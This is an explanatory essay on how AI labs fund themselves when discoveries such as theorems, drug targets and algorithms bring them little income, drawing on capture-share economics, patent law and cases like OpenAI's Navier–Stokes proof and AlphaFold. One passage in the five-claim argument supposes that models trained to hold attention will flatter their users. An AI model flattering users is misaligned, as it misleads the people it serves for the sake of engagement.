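# How AI labs fund themselves when their most valuable outputs are nearly free

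## What does it mean for an AI lab's best outputs to be nearly free?

Frontier labs are the companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They sell access to their models and spend heavily on chips, electricity and staff to build better ones. They also use the models for research, and some of the results are discoveries, such as a theorem, an algorithm or a drug target, that others can write down and reuse. A discovery can be worth a great deal to the world but bring its maker almost no income.

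On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For some 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof establishes that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carries a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together as agents, reached the result 88 hours after the first of them started. Producing a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

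OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison gives a rough check. Labs bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model, those tokens would cost $15 million, and the roughly 130 billion written for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's real cost may be quite different, since it used another model and doesn't pay list price.

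Anyone, including a rival lab, can read OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof for free. The paper and the Lean files are public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, which would have covered only part of the proof's cost.

### The economic terms

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit once the first exists. For the proof, it is the cost of sending a file. For a chatbot's answer, it is the cost of the chip time and electricity the answer uses, which is small but not zero.

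*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) shows that a firm can recover the cost of a design only if it can hold the price of each copy above marginal cost. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If A is the design, X the factory and workers, and F the output, then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If competition pushes the price of a drive down to its marginal cost, revenue covers only the wages and the interest on the factory, leaving nothing to pay for A. The same reasoning applies to an AI lab, with a trained model as A and the data centers that run it as X.

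A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that its supplier can't keep out people who don't pay. A published theorem is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses a radio station to illustrate why markets supply too little of such goods. Bob and Sally would each value the station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Each does better by refusing to pay, whatever the other does, so the station never goes on air. Two drug companies that would both profit from knowing a certain drug target have the same incentive not to pay a lab that could find it.

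Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and the price they actually pay (David Nguyen, *What is generative AI worth?*). To estimate it for AI chatbots, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They calculated from the answers that the average user in March 2026 would want $124.50, which comes to about $172 billion a year for 115 million users in the United States. Nguyen's figure for July 2026 is $183 billion. The worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft was around $14.2 billion in 2025.

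The surplus figure is less certain than it looks. Respondents were answering a survey question and might choose differently if real money were involved. The median user wanted only about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. The calculation also understates the surplus by capping each person's value at $500, an amount that 12% of respondents turned down.

The capture share, written α, is the fraction of an output's total value to society that its maker receives as profit. If a new algorithm is worth $100 million to the world and its maker earns $3 million in profit from it, α is 0.03. In a set of slides, Collis compared $97 billion of American consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 with about $7 billion of revenue, and concluded that roughly 93% of the gains went to consumers. The other 7% is revenue rather than profit, so it doesn't measure α. A lab that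 loses money on a product has a negative α, even if customers value the product highly.

α for the Navier–Stokes proof is also negative if we count only direct income. But OpenAI presents the proof as evidence of how fast its models are improving, and if that evidence attracts customers or investors, the profit they bring should count too.

### Three ways of being nearly free

The phrase "nearly free" covers situations that have little in common for the lab that has to pay its bills.

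Competition has sometimes cut the price. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI reduced the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, as Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The median price of a million tokens had already fallen from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

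Falling prices do not necessarily mean that labs earn less. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes the decline to leaner model designs, better chips and a glut of suppliers, some of whom sell below marginal cost to gain market share. The first two lower a lab's costs along with its prices, while the glut reduces its profit. Higher sales volume may make up for some of the profit lost on each sale. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful AI models are increasing usage* that the price war may hurt margins but is raising demand. Some models also remain expensive. Willison's calculation implies a price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, about forty times the price of Luna.

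A theorem is free for a different reason, which is that its maker cannot stop others from using it after publication. The P2P Foundation's *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, which reproduces an essay by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, gives this example: "once I publish the theorem, anyone can enjoy the theorem." But a lab can leave a proof unpublished, and it can run a secret algorithm in its own data centers for years. Romer treats rivalry as a matter of technology alone, but excludability as a matter of both technology and law. A company may hold a patent on a drug and charge for it, while the drug's biological target is common knowledge.

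Other outputs are free because the lab chooses not to charge for them. One example is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Another is a free chatbot. About three quarters of the users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March 2026 had no paid subscription. The lab has to supply the chips for every free conversation, whereas people who download a model pay for their own. A lab can also close a free chatbot next month, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

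### Access, work for customers, and discoveries

What a lab produces falls into three kinds, and each is cheap, when it is cheap, for its own reasons.

Access to a model is the hardest to classify. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call large language models "quasi-public goods". In their account a model is non-rival until so many people use it that the service becomes congested. It is excludable to whatever degree the firm decides. And it has spillovers, good and bad, on people who never use it. They turn this into an index that averages three scores:

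- spare capacity, q\*/(q\* + Q), where Q is the number of users and q\* the number at which congestion sets in
- openness, 1 − E, where E is the degree to which the firm shuts people out
- net spillovers, the good ones minus the bad ones, divided by the sum of both

The open-weight models scored highest, with Meta's Llama at 0.77 and Alibaba's Qwen at 0.63. Claude scored 0.54, Gemini 0.52 and ChatGPT 0.38. The scores are based on data from 2022 to 2024 and use proxies such as rate limits, license terms and download counts.

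The ranking is less reliable than the classification behind it, because a popular service scores lower on spare capacity simply for being popular. Zhang and Zhang also credit Llama's first place to its spillovers, but in their own figures Qwen scores higher on spillovers (0.60 against 0.55), and Llama leads because of its score for spare capacity (1.00 against 0.30). Their history of OpenAI is more useful. GPT-2, which OpenAI released openly in 2019, scores 0.86, and the closed GPT-4 of 2023 scores 0.37, with the steepest fall in openness. The technology did not force that change. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a firm keeps becoming more closed until the extra profit it makes today equals what it gives up in future users, technical progress and reputation.

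The premise that language models serve millions of people at near-zero marginal cost is fair for one short answer but not for 10,000 agents running for days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from any particular steam engine, which only so many people can use. A model's parameters are like the idea, and the chips that run it are like the engine. OpenAI ran into this limit during the Navier–Stokes effort, when it took agents off the other Millennium problems to concentrate on that one. Access to a closed model is therefore cheap mainly where competition has lowered the price or the lab offers a free tier. Access to an open-weight model is cheap because the lab gave the weights away, though somebody still has to pay for the chips.

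Work for a customer is closer to an ordinary private good. When a model repairs a company's billing software, no one else can use the chips it is running on, the result is of little use outside that company, and a contract can keep it confidential. The lab can refuse to start until the customer pays. Such work becomes nearly free only if rival labs bid the price down.

Romer contrasted a design, which anyone can copy at trivial cost, with a skill such as the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to the second person as to the first. In an AI model, the skill is a file, so it can be copied like a design. A lab can run as many copies as its chips allow, so how much it can charge above the cost of the chips depends on how much better its model is than the next best one.

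The non-excludable sense applies to discoveries. A lab chooses whether to give a discovery away by publishing it, as it does when it releases an open-weight model. Once the discovery is published, the lab can't stop anyone from using it. OpenAI says its agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5. Until it published the proof on September 8, the company could still have chosen to keep it private.

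The same model can do paid work and make discoveries in the same session, and who gets the value of a discovery depends on who was using the model. If a drug company uses paid tokens to find a drug target, the lab earns the price of the tokens. Unless the contract gives the lab a share, the target's value goes to the drug company and, in time, to patients and competitors.

### The argument under examination

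The worry about how labs fund themselves consists of five linked claims, but the later ones do not depend entirely on the earlier ones. For instance, a price war could reduce safety budgets even if no lab had ever proved a theorem.

1. Discoveries by AI labs are very valuable to the world. Support would come from discoveries that people demonstrably use: drugs that reach patients, or algorithms that cut computing bills by a measurable amount. The claim weakens if most results have no application, or if someone else would have found them soon anyway, since the lab has then contributed only the time saved. The second possibility is a live one for OpenAI's proof. A mathematician at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic were already working on closely related problems.

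2. Labs capture little of that value. Low values of α for comparable innovations in the past would count in favor, as would a record of labs publishing results without patents, licenses or fees. Evidence that discoveries pay indirectly would count against it, for example if a famous proof brings in subscribers, or if labs take ownership stakes in the drugs that their models help to find.

3. Somebody must still pay for the research. This seems obvious, but how much somebody must pay is an open matter. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called the Navier–Stokes run a "very expensive process", in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, and added that such costs tend to drop. If they drop far enough, or if discoveries are a by-product of models that paying customers have already financed, the gap to fill is small. Large and lasting losses at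 labs that spend heavily on research would point the other way.

4. To fill the gap, labs turn to products that hold attention, or to zero-sum products, whose buyers gain mainly what someone else loses. The evidence to look for is in the accounts and in the products themselves: a rising share of revenue from advertising, design changes that lengthen conversations without helping the user, sales to customers who use AI to outmaneuver other people. Revenue that comes mostly from subscriptions and business tools that leave their buyers better off would tell against the claim. So would labs dropping attention products that made money. There is also a question of cause. A lab with no funding gap at all might sell advertisements because they are profitable, and in that case free discoveries are not to blame.

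5. Safety suffers. Safety investment here means the money, staff, computing power and delay that a lab accepts in order to make its models less dangerous. The claim predicts that such investment shrinks, at least relative to the rest of the budget, when margins are thin or when revenue depends on attention. It also predicts that models trained to keep people talking will behave worse, for example by flattering their users. It would be in trouble if labs under financial pressure spent as much on safety as comfortable ones do, or if customers turned out to pay extra for models they can trust.

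## How much of a discovery's value does its maker keep?

The idea that people who produce knowledge receive only a small part of its value is much older than AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the classic argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He expected markets to spend too little on research because research is risky, its results are hard to own, and using a result a thousand times costs no more than using it once.

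Insurance does not solve the problem of risk, because an inventor insured against failure has less reason to succeed. Arrow thought a large company could partly insure itself by running many projects, each small compared with its income.

To show why research results are hard to own, Arrow imagines a laboratory that discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, the laboratory would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, any later inventor whom the discovery prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from that inventor's work. No workable patent system could track all these benefits and charge for them. The value of basic research is the hardest to collect, because its results are useful only as an input to other research.

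Selling the information privately is difficult too. A buyer can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Any buyer can also pass on copies. If the inventor does manage to charge, some people will go without a result they could have used at no cost to anyone. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that don't need a profit would have to finance research. Prizes and patent buyouts are other ways to pay for it.

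Arrow also worked out what an inventor could earn if ownership were perfect. Suppose that competing firms make a product for $10 and sell it for $10, and that at a price of p dollars customers buy (12 − p) million units. An invention that cuts the cost to $9 can earn a royalty of $1 on each of 2 million units. If the inventor asked for more, the firms would go back to the old method. The price stays at $10, so the inventor keeps the whole gain.

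If the invention cuts the cost to $2, the most profitable royalty is $5, which lowers the price to $7 and raises sales to 5 million. The inventor earns $25 million and customers gain $10.5 million, so the capture share α is about 0.70. Even with perfect ownership, the maker of a radical invention does not keep all of its value. In practice, inventors seem to keep far less than 70%.

### Nordhaus's 2.2%

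The best-known estimate, from the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), is that innovators capture about 2.2% of the value they create. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* cites this figure as evidence that consumers benefit most from risky investment.

Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and found that most of the gains from higher productivity went to consumers. He inferred how the gains were split from how far higher productivity raised profits or lowered prices relative to wages. He put the innovator's initial share at around 7% and judged that it shrank by about 20% a year, as rivals copied the innovation or replaced it with something better.

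A simplified formula shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. If an innovation brings society the same benefit every year forever, and the innovator's share starts at α₀ and decays at a rate λ, then the share of the total present value is

α = α₀ × r / (r + λ),

where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value compared with money today. With α₀ = 0.07, λ = 0.20 and r = 0.09, α comes to 0.022. At a discount rate of 5% it would be only 0.014, because the distant years, when the innovator earns nothing, count for more.

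The figure is an average over the whole economy, so it includes both patented drugs and innovations nobody tried to own, such as a better way of stacking shelves. Nordhaus also measured innovation by productivity growth, some of which came from university and government researchers who never meant to charge for their work. Longer and healthier lives hardly appear in productivity statistics, so for some medical innovations, the share of their value that companies keep may be lower than his method suggests. But he counted only profit above a normal return on investment, which leaves out part of what repays a company for its research.

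That last omission matters when we compare the estimate with the cost of research. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the United States stops all research for a year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year of research spending, about 2.7% of GDP. But it reaches every later level of income a year late, which makes it 1.8% poorer in each future year. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of these losses is 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of a year's GDP. Dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research.

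Because the calculation uses totals for the whole economy, it includes the cost of failed projects, and profits that one firm takes from another cancel out. It also counts all growth in income per person as a benefit of research, which is generous. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90. If the cost includes all the new equipment that workers need to use the new ideas, the return falls to $4.00. Jones and Summers conservatively estimate the return at about $5, and find that including health benefits or gains to other countries could raise it above $20.

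These are average returns, and an extra dollar may return less. Jones and Summers estimate that it returns between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how quickly additional researchers make each other less productive. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that based its own estimate on their method, is substantially uncertain about the result and doubts that faster innovation should be society's first priority.

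If companies received only 2.2% of $13.30, each dollar of research would earn them 29 cents, and they would soon stop spending. They haven't stopped, so 2.2% must be too low for the projects that companies choose to finance. It is probably more accurate for knowledge in general, including the large part that nobody tries to sell.

### When does a discovery pay for itself?

If V is the value of a discovery to society and C is the cost of finding it, the project pays for its maker only if

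αV > C.

Here α has to mean profit before the cost of the research itself, since C already counts that cost.

If a discovery is worth $1 billion to society, its maker receives $22 million at Nordhaus's average of 2.2%. A project that costs $15 million would therefore earn its maker a $7 million profit. One that costs $50 million would lose its maker $28 million, although society would get back twenty times the cost. The maker would profit from that project only if α, the share it keeps, were above 0.05.

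The same condition gives a minimum α for research as a whole. If a dollar of research brings society $13.30, the dollar pays for itself only when α is above 7.5%. If it brings the more conservative $5, α has to be above 20%.

When a project might fail, its maker must keep a larger share of a success's value to cover the expected costs. If p is the chance of success, the condition becomes pαV > C. According to ITIF, only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval in the United States. At that rate, a company that spends $20 million on each candidate, in the hope of a drug worth $1 billion to society, needs an α of at least 14.5%, compared with 2% if success were certain.

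Willison's list-price estimate of $6.5 million for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a convenient value for C. At an α of 0.022, the proof would have to be worth about $295 million to the world for OpenAI to break even. If α is zero, OpenAI would not break even at any value of V.

### Patents, secrecy, lead time and complementary assets

The size of α depends on how the maker can keep imitators away. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of a 1986 paper, begins with innovators who couldn't keep them away. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

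In Teece's account, patents give considerable protection to new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions. Competitors can often "invent around" patents on other inventions at modest cost, and patents on production processes are especially weak. Patents protect drugs well because a rival who alters the molecule has a new drug, which may not work and has to go through its own trials.

A theorem can't be patented, because American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and mathematics counts as one. An algorithm is a borderline case. A company may be able to patent a particular technical process that uses it, but Teece's example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect is the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of requirements. Applicants can submit sworn declarations to argue that their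 invention is eligible, and the director of the US patent office updated his advice on these declarations on April 30, 2026 (Rogitz 2026, *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance*).

Secrecy works if a firm can sell a product without revealing how it's made, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup. A drug company can't hide its molecule from regulators or rival chemists. A mathematician can keep a theorem secret but will rarely make money that way. Secrecy works best for algorithms, because customers need to see only the output.

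A lab can earn only so much from a secret algorithm, however. Suppose a new method would cut everyone's computing bill by a tenth, and the lab does 5% of the world's computing. If the lab keeps the method to itself, it gets only 5% of the possible savings. It may keep nearly all of the value the method actually produces, but the other 95% of the savings never happen. Arrow added that secrets leak, because using information tends to reveal it and employees move to other firms.

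Lead time, the head start an innovator has before others catch up, can be very short. Royal Crown sold the first canned cola and the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once. Even a few months' lead with an algorithm that cuts computing costs could be worth a good deal to a lab that spends billions on chips. For a theorem, the head start mostly brings prestige and a chance to be first with the follow-up work.

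Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to make money from an idea, such as factories, a sales force or customer support. Teece argues that when an idea is easy to copy, profit depends on access to these assets, especially if they are specialized and hard to replace. In petrochemicals, some firms license a process but keep the recipe for its catalyst secret, so the customer has to keep buying the catalyst from them. A lab that sells access to a model without releasing its parameters is in a similar position.

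AI labs own many of the assets needed to make an algorithm profitable, including data centers and a large customer base. The assets needed for a drug are clinical trials, manufacturing, and relationships with doctors and insurers, and established drug companies have most of those. A lab that finds only a drug target has little to bargain with once the target is known, so it has a reason to develop drugs itself or ask for a royalty. For a theorem, the only such asset of much value may be the model that proved it.

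### Inventions without a human inventor

Drugs can have a high capture share mainly because of patents, and a US patent requires a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on patent applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases, held that only a natural person can be an inventor.

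That left open how much of the inventing a person has to do. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) borrowed a test for joint inventors, under which each person must have made a significant contribution. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach on November 28, 2025. The office reasoned that an AI system can't be a joint inventor, so the test doesn't apply when one person works with AI. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even when the AI generates ideas.

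The remaining test is "conception", which requires a person to have had a specific, settled idea of the invention, not just a general goal or research plan. A chemist who asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and receives one, seems to have had only a goal. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) reports a similar contrast from the law firm Nixon Peabody. A researcher who gives an AI the genetic data of particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions has a fair claim to the result, but one who asks for every possible therapy in all the cancer data would have to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

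The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so it may well grant a doubtful patent. The patent is at risk later, when its owner sues a competitor. The guidance does not bind the courts, and as of November 2026 judges had not ruled on its approach, 商傳媒 reports.

On April 2, 2026, the Federal Circuit ruled that a patent that lists the wrong inventors is invalid if the law provides no way to correct it. Fortress Iron, a fence and railing company, had left a Chinese inventor off its patent applications and later tried to add him but could not find him, as Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) recounts.

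Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) says that if a lawsuit reveals that an AI conceived the whole invention, there is no human to add as an inventor and apparently no way to save the patent. Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could bring down the other claims in the same patent. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which the records show plenty of human activity but don't establish who conceived the invention.

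This can reduce α even if it never reaches a court. *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) argues that anyone appraising an AI-assisted invention should treat doubt about its inventorship as a separate risk and lower the price accordingly.

Copyright follows the same principle. In 2019 Thaler applied to register a picture, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Lack of copyright matters little for a theorem, since copyright would protect only the wording of a proof, not the mathematics. It could matter more for software,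 because competitors may be free to copy code that has no human author.

A lab in this position can keep an invention secret, or have its scientists improve it enough to count as inventors themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration also protects drug makers, with or without a patent, by holding back generic versions of a new chemical drug for about five years and close copies of a new biological drug for twelve.

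### Gilead's hepatitis C cure

The American drug company Gilead Sciences captured a great deal from a single discovery. In 2012 it bought a smaller firm, Pharmasset, for about $11 billion to get sofosbuvir, a pill against hepatitis C. Gilead began selling it as Sovaldi in December 2013, at a list price of $84,000 for a twelve-week course. Sofosbuvir and the combination pills that followed cure more than 90% of patients. Gilead's annual reports give these worldwide sales for its hepatitis C drugs:

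| Year | Sales ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 12.4 |
| 2015 | 19.1 |
| 2016 | 14.8 |
| 2017 | 9.1 |
| 2018 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 2.9 |
| 2020 | 2.1 |

In the first four of those years, Gilead's revenue from the pills was about $55 billion, five times what it had paid for Pharmasset. Not all of that was profit, but the pills cost very little to make compared with their price. If a cure is worth $250,000 to a patient and the health system, and Gilead made $50,000 on it, α would be 0.20, roughly nine times Nordhaus's average.

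Sales then fell by 81% between 2015 and 2018, while the patents were still in force. This was partly because cured patients did not need a second course and no longer infected others, and because doctors had treated many of the sickest people first. Competition also reduced sales. AbbVie brought out a rival treatment at the end of 2014 and a cheaper one in 2017, with a list price of $26,400 for the shortest course, and Gilead gave insurers large discounts. A drug that patients had to take for life might have earned money for longer while doing less good.

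### Which discoveries have a low capture share?

Labs keep the least value from theorems, drug targets and published algorithms. They have almost no way to charge users for these, so their direct income is close to zero however useful the result is. Labs can keep a substantial share of a drug's value if its patent is sound, at least while there are patients left to treat. A secret algorithm can also be profitable if the lab does enough computing to benefit from it. AI-invented drugs are the least certain case, because the patent may be weaker if the lab leaves more of the inventing to its models.

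These differences can lead a lab to choose the less valuable project. Suppose that a theorem is worth $1 billion to the world and has an α of 0.001, while a drug is worth $200 million and has an α of 0.20. The theorem earns its maker $1 million and the drug earns $40 million. If each costs $10 million to find, a lab that needs the money will choose the drug.

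## What have AI labs done with their discoveries so far?

AI labs have given away theorems, used new algorithms in their own data centers, and kept the designs of possible drugs. OpenAI has also suggested taking a share of what its customers discover. The results that labs have given away are mostly ones they would have struggled to charge for. The main exception is AlphaFold 2, a model whose predictions drug companies would probably have paid for.

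### AlphaFold's free database

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Drug designers want to know the shape so they can find a molecule that fits it, but working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment.

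DeepMind published the method and code for AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, in July 2021. It also opened a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later, the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every catalogued protein. Drug companies can use it without paying if they credit the source.

DeepMind had itself benefited from free data. It trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers had spent 50 years filling, mostly at public expense. A common estimate is that determining one structure by experiment costs $100,000, so replacing the archive would cost about $17 billion.

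*A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* (Akdel et al., 2022) found that, across 11 species, AlphaFold 2 gave confident predictions for an average of 25% more amino acids than the older method of inferring a protein's shape from similar proteins. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may be because productive scientists adopted it sooner.

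AlphaFold's predictions do not replace experiments. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) found substantial errors in about a tenth of the predictions that AlphaFold rated most reliable. The database brings in no direct revenue, but we can't say how large a gift it was because none of these studies estimates its value in dollars.

### OpenAI's mathematics

Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published solutions at the start of August 2026 to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the 249-page manuscript came with a complete set of computer-checked proofs, under a license that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially. The computing for all ten cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's list prices, or $200 per problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model,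 Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

On October 6 OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 families of results and that the model tried about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of the chatbot.

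That average leaves out the failures. If the model solved or made progress on 372 problems out of 4,000, it made almost 11 attempts for each success. If a failure takes as much computing as a success, each result takes about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, including the failed attempts. This is still cheap. Even at $1,000 per attempt, five times the August figure, all 4,000 attempts would cost $4 million. Training the model costs much more, but OpenAI would have to pay for that whether or not it used the model for mathematics.

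Others also have to do some of the work of checking the results. Many of the manuscripts have a version that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three papers because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

### The attack on HAWK

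A digital signature proves who sent a message or published software. Future quantum computers may be able to forge the signatures in use today, so the US government is choosing replacements. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on one candidate, HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a way to halve the effective strength of HAWK's keys. A key that would have taken 2^128 steps to break, for example, would now take 2^64, about 18 quintillion times fewer. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

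Since nobody had deployed HAWK, the benefit is the cost governments and companies avoid by never adopting it. If Anthropic had captured the average share of that benefit, 2.2%, it would have broken even at $4.5 million in avoided costs, which seems a small amount for a national standard. But Anthropic had no way to charge for the benefit, so it earned nothing directly.

### What labs gain from free results

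Labs expect to benefit from making these discoveries. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop better tools for those fields. Problems with checkable answers are also useful for training, because a lab can automatically reward a model for solving them.

Another benefit is reputation. Mills (2026) writes in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that AI companies want to be able to say they cured cancer or solved mathematics. Mills also describes coding and cybersecurity as the core strengths of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the HAWK attack is a good advertisement for something Anthropic already sells. Investors are another audience. Ellis-Taitt (2026) points out in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing named the potential to discover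 cures first among AI's benefits.

Famous results may help a lab hire, but some of the fame goes to the scientists, who can leave. John Jumper helped develop AlphaFold and shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Jumper has since moved to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*.

A discovery can also damage a lab's reputation. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Axios saw the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished discoveries.

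Anthropic faced a similar complaint in September, when it said that Claude had helped find a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his former team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations. Even so, customers who are scientists may keep their best ideas away from a lab's products if they worry about losing credit.

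Some mathematicians want labs to stop trying hard problems on private models. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study asked for this on September 29, warning of a "two-tier system" in which labs get ahead of everyone else. A week later, OpenAI followed some of the group's advice by publishing how much computing it had used and how many problems it had tried. But the results came from a private model, and OpenAI argues that testing private models on such problems is important. It has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI, and says it is working to release the model.

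### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centers

Google has used some of its algorithms to cut its own costs. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. A user supplies a working program and a way to score it. Google's Gemini models generate changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the next round starts from the best ones, as Google Cloud explains.

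Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to its machines. When a machine runs out of memory, Borg can't use its remaining processing power. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for matching jobs to machines that leaves less capacity unusable. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Google had used the rule for over a year by May 2025, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

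Alphabet's capital spending was about $91 billion in 2025, most of it on servers and data centers. If 0.7% more capacity saves 0.7% of that budget, the rule is worth about $640 million a year. The saving may well be smaller, because scattered leftover capacity is less useful than new machines.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that step 23% faster on average, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The step is a small part of training, so total training time fell by only about 1%.

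The scheduling rule is only a few lines of code, and DeepMind published it in a technical paper. Google gave up little, since the rule suits Google's own mix of jobs and machines, and few other companies have enough machines to save much with it. A company can recover the cost of developing an algorithm like this without patenting it or keeping it secret if the company is also its largest user.

Since July 2026, all Google Cloud customers have been able to buy access to AlphaEvolve (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). They can use it to search for improvements to their own chips or delivery routes, and Google earns money from the search whether or not the result is worth much.

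### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

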